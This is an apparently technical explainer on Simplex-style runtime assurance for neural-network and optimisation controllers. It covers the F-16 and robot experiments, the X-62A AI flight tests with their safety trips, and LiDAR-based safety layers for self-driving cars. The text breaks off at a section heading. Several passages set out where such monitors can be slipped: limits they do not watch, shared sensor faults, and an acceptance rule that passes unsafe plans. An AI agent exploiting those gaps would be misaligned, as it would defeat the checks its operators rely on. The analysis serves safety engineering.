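The classic Simplex design needs a backup controller that engineers have proved safe for every state in which it might take over. The ellipsoid rule provides this proof for a linear plant, but there is no comparably direct method for most aircraft and robots. The best controllers for these machines are often ones that nobody can verify in advance, such as neural networks or programs that solve an optimisation problem at every step. Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues show in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS* that a system can use such a controller as its backup and still be provably safe, if the monitor checks each of the backup's plans before relying on it. They call the design Black-Box Simplex because the proof uses no knowledge of how either controller works.

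### Checking one plan at a time

In Black-Box Simplex, engineers do not compute a recoverable set in advance. The backup has to produce a specific plan, which is a list of commands for the coming steps, and the monitor tests only that plan. The monitor also stores the last plan that passed. Each control step works as follows:

1. The learned controller reads the state and proposes one command.
2. The backup builds a plan that starts with the learned controller's command and continues with commands meant to bring the plant to safety.
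3. The monitor predicts where the plan would take the plant. The plan passes if every predicted state is inside the safety envelope and the plant would stay inside while repeating the last command forever. A plan that passes replaces the stored one. If it fails, the monitor keeps the stored plan.
4. The monitor sends the first command of the stored plan to the actuators and deletes it from the list. If only one command is left, the monitor keeps it and repeats it.

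Suppose a car is 30 metres from a wall and moving toward it at 10 metres per second. It can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and each step lasts one second. The learned controller proposes holding the speed, and the backup plan is to hold that speed for one second, brake for two and then stay still. The car would stop 10 metres short of the wall, so the plan passes and the car holds its speed.

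A second later, the wall is 20 metres away, and the learned controller outputs a command to accelerate at 5 metres per second squared. The car would need 35 metres to accelerate for a second and then stop, so no plan that begins with this command can pass, and the monitor uses the next command in the stored plan, which is to brake. After one second of braking, the car is 12.5 metres from the wall and moving at 5 metres per second. If the learned controller now outputs a command to hold that speed, the car would need only 7.5 metres to do so for a second and then stop, so a new plan can pass and the learned controller regains control.

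If the backup had a bug and proposed braking too late, the monitor would reject its plan and the car would brake earlier than it needed to. A faulty backup therefore reduces performance but doesn't cause a crash.

### Why neither controller needs a proof

The plant's state *x* evolves as *x*ᵢ₊₁ = f(*x*ᵢ, *u*ᵢ, *w*ᵢ), where *u* is the command and *w* is a disturbance such as a gust. Sheikhi and colleagues call a plan permanently safe from *x*ᵢ if following it, and then repeating its last command forever, keeps the plant inside the envelope for every disturbance included in the model. They prove that the plant never leaves the envelope, whatever the two controllers do, if the system starts with a permanently safe plan in storage and the monitor accepts only permanently safe plans.

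The proof is by induction, like the one for the original switching rule, but it shows that the stored plan is permanently safe at every step, instead of that the state is recoverable. The monitor replaces the stored plan only with another permanently safe one, and after the plant carries out the first command, the rest of the plan is still permanently safe.

A monitor that rejected every proposal would also satisfy this theorem, so Sheikhi and colleagues prove a second one about performance. They show that the learned controller's command reaches the actuators at every step if three conditions hold: each of its commands leaves some safe continuation, the backup finds a safe continuation whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every permanently safe plan. Real components meet these conditions only some of the time, and experiments are needed to measure how often.

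The induction also needs a first plan. Without one, the theorem guarantees nothing, because the monitor has no fallback if the first proposal fails. Sheikhi and colleagues argue that one safe plan from a known starting state is much easier to find than a controller that is safe from every state. For robots at rest, the first plan can be to stay put, and for aircraft it can be to fly in separate circles forever. An operator could also keep the plant under conventional control until the monitor has accepted a plan, then connect the learned controller. But a monitor that restarts in flight and loses its stored plan would again have no fallback.

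### Up to fifteen aircraft on a collision course

In the F-16 experiments, the neural networks are part of the backup, and the main controller is a simple autopilot. The aircraft start evenly spaced around a circle, facing its centre, and the autopilot flies each one toward a waypoint beyond the far side. The autopilot alone would make them collide at the centre.

The networks come from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system was originally a look-up table of hundreds of gigabytes, which other researchers compressed into neural networks with some loss of accuracy. A network takes the relative position of two aircraft and outputs an advisory: no action, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

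Sheikhi and colleagues had several reasons not to trust this backup. Nobody had proved even the original table correct. Most analysis of the system covered two aircraft, but here each aircraft ran it against every other aircraft. The advice also assumes that an aircraft turns at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second as soon as it receives the command, whereas an F-16 has to roll before its heading changes.

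Each simulated F-16 had 16 state variables and flew at 807 feet per second, and the system chose new commands every two seconds. The monitor accepted a plan only if no aircraft stalled or otherwise left the model's limits and every pair kept the required distance. At the end of the plan, all the aircraft also had to be banked by less than 15 degrees and to have been moving apart for several seconds. Two aircraft moving apart in straight, steady flight never approach each other again, so such a plan is permanently safe if the aircraft then fly straight. An aircraft that stayed banked at 15 degrees would still turn by about 0.6 degrees per second at this speed, so the final command has to level the wings.

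Aviation authorities treat a horizontal separation below 500 feet as a near mid-air collision. The monitor required 1,500 feet, except in two of the three runs with seven aircraft.

| Aircraft | Diameter of starting circle | Closest approach using the networks directly | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90,000 ft | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 70,000 ft | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
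| 7 | 70,000 ft | 277 ft | No collision with a required distance of 1,500, 1,000 or 500 ft |
| 15 | 90,000 ft | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, both the networks alone and Black-Box Simplex were safe, but the networks alone sent the aircraft on much wider detours. Black-Box Simplex overrode the autopilot only when necessary, so the aircraft flew straighter and passed closer together. With fifteen aircraft, they formed something like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed. The required distance between aircraft could be changed by editing one number in the monitor, whereas ACAS Xu would have required recomputing the table and retraining the networks.

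The fifteen aircraft cleared the required distance by only six inches, so that distance has to include any margin for wind or an inaccurate model.

Sheikhi and colleagues do not report how many of the networks' commands were unsafe or how often the monitor rejected a plan. Since the theorem rules out collisions in an undisturbed simulation, the main finding is that flawed networks, used far outside their intended purpose, still produced enough acceptable plans for the aircraft to get across.

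### Robots that stay safe but never arrive

A second set of experiments, with simulated robots on a flat surface, gives a better idea of how much the overrides reduce performance. The robots start on a circle of radius 10 and have to reach the opposite side while staying at least 1.7 units apart. Both the main controller and the backup use model-predictive control instead of neural networks, solving an optimisation problem at each step to choose the accelerations for the next ten steps. The main controller pulls the robots toward their targets, and the backup pushes them out of the circle. Sheikhi and colleagues made unsafe versions of both controllers by stopping the optimisation early.

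With seven robots, the backup once produced a plan with two crossing paths. The monitor rejected it, and the stored plan brought the robots out safely. In a run with twelve robots, the monitor rejected ten proposed plans, but all the robots still arrived, and no two came closer together than 1.724.

The system did much worse in repeated 200-step trials, with 20 for each number of robots. On average, 42% of the robots reached or came close to their targets in groups of 11, 8% in groups of 12, and none in groups of 13 or more. A conflict between two robots sent the whole group back to the stored plan, which pushed every robot outward. A few steps later, the main controller regained control and drove them into another conflict. The robots could repeat this cycle indefinitely without colliding or reaching their targets.

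Sheikhi and colleagues reduced the problem with "command blending". When a plan fails, the monitor gives one of the conflicting robots its commands from the stored plan, keeps the other robots' new commands, and checks the mixture. It repeats this with further robots until a mixture passes. In the worst case, all of them follow the stored plan, which is known to be safe. With blending, all the robots succeeded in groups of 11, 94% in groups of 13 and 59% in groups of 16. Blending requires more computation, since a group of 16 may need up to 16 further checks in one step.

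### What the monitor has to get right

Black-Box Simplex needs no proof that the backup controller is safe, but it needs a much more capable monitor. The ellipsoid monitor evaluates one quadratic expression, whereas the F-16 monitor simulates up to 240 state variables governed by nonlinear equations. For a level A function, both the simulation software and the aircraft model would need level A evidence. ASTM F3269 also lists the recovery function among the parts that must be assured, so an applicant would have to persuade the authority that checking every plan is an acceptable substitute for assuring the program that generates them.

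The acceptance rule in the robot experiments is short, but it can accept an unsafe plan. The monitor checks that the robots stay 1.7 apart during the plan. It then extends a straight line forward from each robot's final position, in its direction of travel, and accepts the plan if none of the lines cross. Two robots travelling toward each other on parallel lines one unit apart would pass this test and then come within one unit of each other, although Sheikhi and colleagues state that robots which pass will not collide later. The backup pushes the robots outward, so this case may never have arisen in the experiments, but the safety theorem does not hold for a monitor that can accept such a plan. The F-16 rule avoids the problem because it requires the aircraft to be moving apart.

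The monitor also has to finish each check on time. If a check takes too long, the monitor abandons it and uses the stored plan, so a slow check is safe as long as the monitor enforces the deadline. However, frequent timeouts prevent the learned controller's plans from being used. For seven robots, a laptop took about 2 milliseconds to check a plan in a control step of 300 milliseconds, even when the calculation allowed for sensor errors or small disturbances.

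Sheikhi and colleagues' simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, so one processor handling all fifteen could simulate only about 7 seconds ahead in each two-second step. That is too short for many avoidance manoeuvres, because even a strong turn takes 30 seconds to change an aircraft's heading by 90 degrees. Giving each aircraft its own processor would extend the prediction to about 110 seconds, and faster code would also lengthen it.

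These figures come from a simulation that predicts a single path for each plan. To allow for gusts or sensor errors, the monitor would need reachability analysis, which Sheikhi and colleagues consider currently intractable for large nonlinear systems. The range of possible paths also widens with longer plans, because a fixed list of commands cannot correct for drift. The proof that fifteen F-16s will not collide therefore applies only to aircraft that behave exactly as the model predicts.

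### Giving control back to the network

The original Simplex design avoided cycles like those of the robots by disabling the new controller after an override until a person re-enabled it. A learned controller that makes occasional mistakes would then be disabled for most of a mission. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) keeps the original design's verified backup but adds a rule for returning control to the network and a method for retraining it.

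The rule for returning control to the network has to be stricter than the rule for overriding it, or the system would switch back and forth near the boundary. In one version, the monitor simulates the network's control for several steps (ten in most experiments) and returns control only if no override would occur. In the other, the monitor returns control only once the plant is some distance inside the boundary.

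Phan and colleagues used the second version for a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 metres per second. The backup controller stops the rover, turns it to a clear heading and sets off again. At full speed the rover needs 0.2 metres to stop, and it must stay 0.2 metres from any obstacle. A small allowance for gaps between the sensors brings the override boundary to 0.41 metres from the nearest obstacle. The monitor returns control to the network at 0.81 metres, which leaves at least four steps before another override.

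A simpler rule is to wait for a fixed time after an override. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) applied it to a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. They ran about 1.2 million simulations of the backup, a conventional path-following controller, and found that it could take up to 12.45 seconds to settle, so they made that the minimum wait.

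On a track with square corners, the trained network alone averaged 0.73 metres per second but strayed up to 1.375 metres from the path. Inside the Simplex design, the robot stayed within the limit, but its average speed fell to 0.492 metres per second, almost no faster than the 0.490 it averaged with the backup controller. At that speed it covers about 6 metres in 12.45 seconds, and the straight sections are only 7.5 to 10 metres long.

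The simulations also underestimated how far the robot could stray after a switch to the backup. They predicted at most 0.681 metres, but the maximum was 0.936 metres with a deliberately undertrained network. Jäger and colleagues attribute this to sharp corners that the simulated paths did not include. The robot stayed within its limit only because the designers had left enough room for the error.

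### Retraining after an override

In Neural Simplex, the network keeps computing commands while the backup is in control, but they do not reach the actuators. A simulation predicts what each command would have done over one step, and a reinforcement learning program scores the result and adjusts the network. For the rover, a command that would have triggered an override scores −20,000, one that reaches the target scores 10,000, and any other command loses points in proportion to the remaining distance to the target. Phan and colleagues chose not to train the network to copy the backup's commands, because it might then perform no better than the backup.

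An experiment on a simulated inverted pendulum tested whether penalising bad commands during training helps. For some networks, the training program replaced each command from which the backup controller could not recover with one of the backup's own, and trained only on the replacement. For others, it kept the bad command as a training example and attached a penalty. After a million training steps, the networks trained on replacements issued an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, and the networks trained with penalties never did. The result was the same with two learning algorithms. The first group probably failed because it had no examples of what to avoid.

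The rover had to reach a target in a field of twelve obstacles. The monitor overrode the network in 456 of 10,000 runs, and the backup's time in control allowed about 71,000 retraining updates. Phan and colleagues then ran each version of the network without the backup from the same 1,000 starting positions, stopping a run when the monitor would have overridden the network. For comparison, they continued the original training without the Simplex design.

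| Network | Runs that needed an override | Runs that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| After original training (5 million steps) | 100 | 865 |
| After 20,000 retraining updates | 79 | 872 |
| After 50,000 retraining updates | 43 | 907 |
| After 71,000 retraining updates | 8 | 970 |
| After 71,000 more updates of original training | 108 | 668 |
| After 3 million more updates of original training | 78 | 879 |

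Retraining worked much better than extending the original training, which started from random positions, probably because retraining concentrated on states near the override boundary. But the obstacles were in the same places throughout, so part of the improvement may be specific to that course. The retrained network still needed an override in 8 of the 1,000 runs, so it could not replace the monitor.

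It is harder to design a backup for the artificial pancreas, a device that automatically delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Insulin cannot be removed once delivered, so the backup can only turn off the pump. A state is recoverable only if blood glucose would stay above 4 millimoles per litre with the pump off, and the monitor has to intervene before an overdose.

Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network and ran it in 10,000 simulations. The monitor overrode it in 250 of the first 400 simulations and in none of the rest. Without the backup, the original network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs, while the retrained network never did. They report only 61 updates to the network, which is hard to reconcile with a procedure that updates it at least once after each of the 250 overrides. The simulated patient followed a simple linear model with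 no meals, and the controller could observe the patient's full state, including insulin levels that a real device would have to estimate. The guarantee covers only low blood glucose, because turning off the pump cannot stop glucose from rising too high.

Retraining in service leaves the Simplex guarantee intact, but it would put the network outside the first issue of the SAE and EUROCAE guidance.

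## Learned pilots in the X-62A fighter aircraft

Since December 2022, machine-learning agents have also flown the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in California, with a human safety pilot on board. The aircraft's main protection against the agents' mistakes is a system from the 1990s that engineers designed for a different purpose.

The X-62A is a flying simulator. Its computers can make it respond to the stick like another aircraft, such as a C-17 transport, so test pilots can try a design without waiting for a prototype. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *X-62 Variable-Stability In-Flight Test Aircraft* lists only one example, which first flew in April 1992. The US Air Force called it the NF-16D until June 2021, and many people still call it VISTA, for Variable In-flight Simulator Test Aircraft.

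This kind of simulator regularly runs unverified flight-control software, including designs that turn out to be hard to fly. Its engineers therefore needed a way to confine untrusted controllers long before any of them were neural networks.

### From the agent's command to the control surfaces

The Air Force upgraded the aircraft before the first AI flights. ASDNews' *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air* (2023) lists two pieces of Lockheed Martin software and an updated simulation system from Calspan, which supports the aircraft's experimental controls. One of the Lockheed Martin programs, the System for Autonomous Control of the Simulation (SACS), connects an agent to the aircraft.

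In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe this connection for a safety module they flew in 2024. SACS sends the module the aircraft's state, and the module returns a roll rate and a normal load factor, the number of g the pilot feels when the aircraft pulls up or turns. SACS converts the load factor into a pitch rate. Lower layers of software then calculate how far to move the elevator, ailerons and rudder.

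In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a neural network flying a simulated X-62A issued the same two commands plus a throttle setting. If the agents in the real aircraft used the same interface, they chose how hard to turn, and conventional software moved the control surfaces.

The simulation system runs alongside the F-16's original flight control computer, according to Calspan's *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight* (2022). Disconnecting the experimental software therefore leaves the pilot with a working F-16.

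### What a safety trip does

The disconnection can happen automatically, through what the Test Pilot School at Edwards calls "safety trips". The Air Current reports that the 2022 upgrade did not change the system, which monitors over 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft, and then transfers control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially" before they slowly improve.

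That delay is tolerable only if the limits leave room for it. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) explain in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* that the simulation system keeps experiments within a smaller envelope than the F-16's, which gives the safety pilot space to recover. The system may monitor quantities such as angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), sideslip, airspeed, load factor, roll rate, and the position and speed of each control surface. The paper does not give the numerical limits, so outsiders cannot check how much room the pilot has.

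The trips also guard against broken equipment. In *A Limited Evaluation of Predicting Pilot Opinion of Aircraft Handling Qualities*, Kivioja, Larson and colleagues (1996) counted more than 100 trips that protect the aircraft from excessive loads, sensor or computer failures, and structural vibration. But in the same test, the team had to drop six of the 18 simulated aircraft it had requested because they either tripped off in flight or matched the requested behaviour poorly. A trip could likewise take control away from an agent that flies well but close to a limit.

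A separate unit appears to enforce the limits. Calspan's *VISTA In-Flight Simulator* (2005) calls it the VISTA Integrity Monitor, which has four redundant channels and backs up the safety pilot. The brochure describes the simulation computers as not critical to flight safety, so engineers can change their software without extensive verification. The Air Current reports that the trips stayed the same, which suggests that the monitor is still in use, although neither that report nor Calspan's 2022 announcement names it.

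Four channels protect against a hardware failure in one of them, but not against a wrong limit that all four share. The brochure does not say whether the monitor and the experimental software read the same sensors. If they do, one undetected sensor fault could give both false readings.

The trips respond only to the aircraft's own motion, so an agent can fly into another aircraft at a normal speed, load factor and angle of attack without triggering them. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues planned a hypothetical test in which a neural network would join another aircraft in formation. They added a second automatic system to prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside its airspace, because the trips do neither. In a 2015 formation test with VISTA, which used a conventional autopilot, an automatic air-collision system only recorded when it would have acted, and the safety pilot was responsible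 for avoiding a collision.

### Dogfights over Edwards

The first AI flights avoided this risk by using simulated opponents. Edwards Air Force Base reports 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022, and ASDNews reports over 17 hours under AI control. Two programmes shared the flights. The Air Force Research Laboratory's agents fought at long range, while those of Air Combat Evolution (ACE) practised dogfighting, or combat within visual range.

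ACE is a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory supplied its agents. According to I-Connect007's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*, DARPA had planned to test the agents on smaller aircraft first, but skipped that phase because the X-62A was available, which saved a year or more.

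In 2023 the agents flew against F-16s with human pilots. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports 21 test flights and over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. The agents began with defensive manoeuvres and progressed to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, aircraft on a collision course would have covered that distance in 1.1 seconds. A safety pilot therefore had to judge the pass well before they were that close, and the trips would not have detected the danger.

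Changes to the software average almost 5,000 lines per flight. Kohler calls this software flight-critical, whereas Calspan said in its brochure that the simulation system was not. Both can be right, because the experimental software moves the control surfaces, but the trips and the safety pilot are supposed to prevent its errors from destroying the aircraft. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory says that the design of the trips let the team update agents and fly them again within hours. Gray told The Air Current that every test counted as "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying. His assessment carries weight because he flew as a safety pilot, but he was describing his own school's programme.

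Kohler also reports that the pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. Pilots use this switch to disconnect the agent by hand, but a safety trip disconnects it automatically, so safety trips may still have occurred. The statement covers only the dogfights, and Kohler does not say how many of the 21 flights included one.

No public count of the automatic trips is known. A count would be more informative than the pilots' record because it would show how often the agents flew the aircraft to the edge of its permitted envelope. Even if the agents had flown all 17 hours in December 2022 without a trip, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that they caused fewer than about one trip every six hours on average.

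### Evading missiles in 2026

Lockheed Martin announced another series of tests in February 2026. In a project called Have Remy, students at the Test Pilot School helped the company develop an agent that evades missiles, and then flew it on the X-62A. The Aviationist, citing the company's release, reports that it was the first Lockheed Martin agent to control the aircraft directly. Lockheed trained the agent on billions of simulated missions and reports over 100 test points in flight, each a planned manoeuvre or condition.

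The company describes the manoeuvres as three-dimensional and "at the limits" of the aircraft's flight envelope. They should therefore have brought the agent closer to the trips than ordinary flying would, so the missing count of trips matters more here. Lockheed says the tests showed robust transfer from simulation to flight, but the passages quoted in The Aviationist give no measure of how closely the two matched. The students also gave feedback on new software that monitors whether an agent behaves in the air as it did in simulation. This check might reveal a problem before the aircraft reaches a physical limit, but it cannot replace such limits, because an agent can repeat in flight a mistake it made in the simulator.

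### A pilot who tries to break the limits

Singletary and colleagues published much more detail about their tests, although the pilot was human. Over five flights in September 2024, their module, Guardrails, had to keep the X-62A within limits on load factor, altitude and position while the pilot tried to violate them.

Guardrails is a more gradual form of run-time assurance than a safety trip. It repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's present state, a level turn of up to 180 degrees. It then calculates a margin, *h*, which is roughly how close that turn would bring the aircraft to a limit. The margin is zero or more only if the aircraft would stay within every limit during the turn and finish in a state from which the backup can keep it safe. The command that reaches the aircraft is a mixture:

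*u* = (1 − λ)*u*_pilot + λ*u*_backup, with λ = e^(−β*h*) for *h* ≥ 0.

The constant β sets how early the backup begins to intervene. With β = 1 and a margin of 3, λ is 0.05 and the pilot has almost full control. At a margin of 0.5, λ is 0.61. If the pilot then commands 0.5 g to push the nose down while the backup commands 1.5 g, the aircraft receives a command of about 1.1 g. At a margin of zero, the backup has full control. The safety proof would also cover a neural network in the pilot's place, provided its commands do not jump as the state changes.

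In the altitude test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then dive through a floor of 18,700 feet, but the aircraft stayed between them. In another test, the pilot tried for about 25 seconds to roll toward the edge of the permitted airspace, but Guardrails kept the aircraft flying parallel to the edge.

Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes, but the aircraft exceeded one of its limits. When the pilot pulled hard on the stick, Guardrails capped the command at 4 g, but the measured load factor exceeded that by a fraction of a g. In the model, the load factor approaches its commanded value without overshooting, but the real aircraft overshot. A lower cap would have allowed for this error.

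The tests also exposed two problems that the safety proof does not address. When the pilot kept pushing toward the altitude floor, the aircraft bounced gently up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, because Guardrails did not control airspeed or limit the pitch angle. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack. A module like this protects only the quantities its designers listed, so an agent confined by it could still cause trouble through one they left out.

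### The ground-collision system on ordinary F-16s

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has been in service on F-16s since autumn 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain, and if it predicts a collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

The system has to predict because no fixed altitude would work as a trigger. An F-16 diving at 45 degrees and 700 feet per second loses about 1,100 feet in a 5 g pull-up. If it is upside down and needs two seconds to roll upright first, it loses almost 1,000 feet more. In a wings-level dive of 10 degrees at the same speed, the same pull-up takes less than 60 feet. A system that always acted at 2,100 feet would repeatedly take control from pilots who were flying low on purpose and in no danger.

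Such unnecessary interventions, known as nuisance activations, are a safety problem because pilots may switch off a system that interrupts them too often. An intervention can also do harm directly. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues cite a requirement from the development of Auto GCAS that the recovery not injure the pilot or damage the aircraft.

The May 2016 incident over Arizona, in which the system saved an unconscious student, also shows why its designers did not rely on a person to act. Hobbs and colleagues report that a warning sounded as the aircraft passed 11,000 feet, followed by a command to pull up at around 8,000. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, called three times for the student to recover. None of this helped, and Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft up at about the time of the third call.

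The 2016 save shows that the system can work in service. Measuring its reliability would require the total number of saves, the number of crashes it failed to prevent and the rate of nuisance activations, none of which appear in the account of the incident. The save is still a kind of evidence that the X-62A has not produced, because it happened on an ordinary training flight with no safety pilot to take over.

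### Flying without a safety pilot

On the X-62A, automatic protection acts first and a human is the final backup, the reverse of Auto GCAS. If the agents move to uncrewed aircraft, they will lose that backup. The US Air Force plans to deliver over a thousand uncrewed Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which would fly with crewed fighters. On these aircraft, an automatic trip could still disconnect the agent and stabilise the flight, but another controller would then have to fly the aircraft home. The X-62A flights do not test such a controller, because the safety pilot does that job.

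The safety pilot also handles situations that nobody has programmed. In the formation test planned by Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, for example, the safety pilot would take control if an unexpected aircraft came close. Conditions for such flights can be quite favourable. This test would take place in daylight and clear weather, at altitudes that rule out hitting the ground, with every scenario planned in advance.

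The agents have also had an easier time sensing their surroundings than they would in combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that VISTA lacked real-world sensors and did not face contested environments or uncooperative opponents. The Air Force has since ordered a radar for the X-62A, which The Aviationist expects to show whether agents can identify threats for themselves. The radar will make the tests more realistic, but it also adds a type of error the current trips cannot detect. An agent that misreads the radar could turn toward a real aircraft without exceeding any limit on its own speed, load factor or angle of attack.

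## A self-driving car's safety layer that uses the network's output

The monitors in the earlier cases used data such as speed, altitude or the positions of other aircraft, none of which came from the learned software. In a self-driving car, the monitor's data often comes from a learned component. A neural network turns camera and laser data into a list of nearby objects, and the rest of the software plans around that list. If the network leaves out a parked lorry, the car can drive into it even though every later component works correctly. A monitor that uses the same list cannot detect the mistake.

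*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines four fatal crashes that have public investigation reports. In three of them, the car's software failed to detect a truck, a semi-trailer or a roadside crash cushion in the car's path. In the fourth, the software reclassified a pedestrian and then ignored the person.

In this design, the monitor detects obstacles itself. The "mission layer" is ordinary self-driving software, here Baidu's Apollo 5.0, and includes the neural networks. The "safety layer" uses Depth Clustering, a conventional program that finds obstacles in data from a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams.

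### A detector with a provable range

The safety layer's task is simpler than the network's. To keep the car from hitting an object, it needs only the distance to the object's nearest point and a line on the road that the car must not cross. It does not need to distinguish a van from a wall. Underestimating the distance only causes early braking, but any overestimate has to stay within a known bound.

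The LiDAR rotates a vertical stack of lasers. In each direction, the program starts with the point measured by the lowest beam, which it treats as road. It then works upward, computing the slope of the line from each point to the next. The slope is near zero on a flat road and 90 degrees on an upright surface. If the slope changes by more than a threshold, 10 degrees in the tests, the program classes that point and all those above it as an obstacle.

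Bansal and colleagues prove when the program will detect an upright object. If two beams hit the object, the slope goes from 0 to 90 degrees in two changes, so at least one change is 45 degrees or more and the program detects the object. If only one beam hits it, detection depends on the slope between that hit and the point where the beam below hits the road. If that point is 4 metres in front of the object, a hit 0.5 metres up gives a slope of 7 degrees, which the program classifies as road, while a hit 0.8 metres up gives 11 degrees, which it classifies as an obstacle.

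The beams spread apart with distance, so a distant object has to be taller for enough of them to hit it. The minimum height rises and falls as individual beams move on and off the object, so Bansal and colleagues bound it from above with a straight line. The program detects every object at distance *x* whose height *y* satisfies *y* ≥ *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the LiDAR, its mounting and the program's settings.

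The proof assumes that every beam that hits something solid returns a signal, which may not happen in smoke or fog, or with very dark, shiny or transparent surfaces. At least one beam must also hit the road in front of the object, and the object must be wide enough (about 17 centimetres at 75 metres for one LiDAR used in the tests). Extensions cover leaning surfaces, gaps under vehicles, slopes and sensor noise. The proof covers only the step that separates obstacles from road. Later steps filter out noise and draw boundaries around objects, and a filter that deleted a real obstacle would break the guarantee.

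### From detection range to safe speed

If the car can count on detecting an obstacle only at distance D, it must be able to stop within D. With a delay of L seconds before braking starts and a deceleration of *a*, the condition and the resulting speed limit are

D = *v*L + *v*²/(2*a*), so *v* = √((*a*L)² + 2*a*D) − *a*L.

Bansal and colleagues give their simulated car a deceleration of 7.5 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.01 seconds, and use the rear of a saloon car, 0.75 metres high, as the obstacle. The limit is 17.71 metres per second, or 64 kilometres per hour, at which D is about 21 metres. The LiDAR has a range of 100 metres, but its 32 beams are on average 1.3 degrees apart. Neighbouring beams are about half a metre apart at 21 metres and 1.4 metres apart at 60 metres, where the saloon's rear could fit between two of them.

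Weather can reduce the speed limit further. Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts a LiDAR's range to a tenth. This car's LiDAR would then have a range of 10 metres, and the car's limit would be about 12 metres per second. Dense fog cuts the range to a hundredth. The beams would be too weak to detect even the road, so the guarantee would not hold at any speed.

The delay of 0.01 seconds looks optimistic. In the slowest measured cases, detection took 38 milliseconds and the remaining checks took 10. A total delay of 48 milliseconds lowers the limit only to 17.4 metres per second, but it excludes the wait for new data. A LiDAR that scans twice a second, as in the 2026 tests described below, would reduce the limit to about 14.

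While the car drives, the safety layer compares the obstacles it detects with those the network detects. If the network has missed an obstacle that the car could hit on its planned path before stopping, the safety layer brakes to a full stop. If the network has detected the obstacle, the safety layer does not intervene, even if the car is about to hit it. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer jumping into the road, where hitting the deer may be better than causing a collision with other vehicles. The safety layer cannot determine which outcome is better, so it does not protect against bad decisions about detected obstacles. The guarantee also covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away.

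### Tests on recorded and simulated roads

Bansal and colleagues tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. The scenes had 98,224 labelled objects, of which 7,565 posed a collision risk and were far enough away for the main LiDAR. An automatic comparison matched 7,402 of these with the detector's output. Bansal and colleagues inspected the other 163 by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a vehicle that the detector had split into several pieces. They therefore report no missed obstacles. However, they judged the disputed cases themselves, and the same vehicle can appear in many consecutive frames, so the result is much weaker evidence than 7,565 separate obstacles would provide.

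They also planned 2,400 simulator runs in which the car approached a stationary vehicle at 5 to 40 metres per second, starting 10 to 100 metres away. When the starting speed was below the limit, a car whose network failed to detect the vehicle did as well as one that braked immediately. Neither could avoid every collision, because some runs started 10 metres from the vehicle and the car needs 15 metres to stop from 15 metres per second. Above the limit, the car with the failed detection collided more often. The highest speed tested below the limit was 15 metres per second, so the experiment does not show whether 17.71 metres per second is safe.

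*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) combines this approach with a conventional control Simplex for air taxis that land near homes and workplaces. Coming to a full stop, as a car can, is less useful for an aircraft that still has to land.

### Giving the network a second attempt

Even for a car, stopping whenever the network misses something is a poor response if there is room to drive around it. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, let the two layers exchange information in both directions. The safety layer can send its findings to the learned layer before it overrides it:

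1. The learned layer proposes an action.
2. The safety layer checks the action against its constraints, such as the positions of detected obstacles. If the action passes, the car carries it out.
3. If the action fails, the safety layer sends the constraints to the learned layer and requests a new action.
4. If the new action passes the same check, the car carries it out. Otherwise, the safety layer uses its own safe action, which is to brake.

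Bansal and colleagues prove that the chosen action always satisfies the constraints, assuming that the check never passes an action that violates them, that the safety layer always has a safe action available, and that the detector's operating conditions hold. The result follows because the chosen action is either the safe action or one of the learned layer's two proposals that has passed the check.

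This theorem covers a single step. Bansal and colleagues assume that a safe action will still exist at the next step only when the car uses the safety layer's own action. For the network's actions, the constraints need the same look-ahead as the classical switching rule. The speed limit and the check over the car's stopping time provide much of that look-ahead.

The second attempt also takes time, and the algorithm sets no deadline for it. If the safety layer waits 0.2 seconds for an answer before braking, the safe speed in the earlier example falls from 17.71 to about 16.3 metres per second.

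### Which learned outputs the safety layer may use

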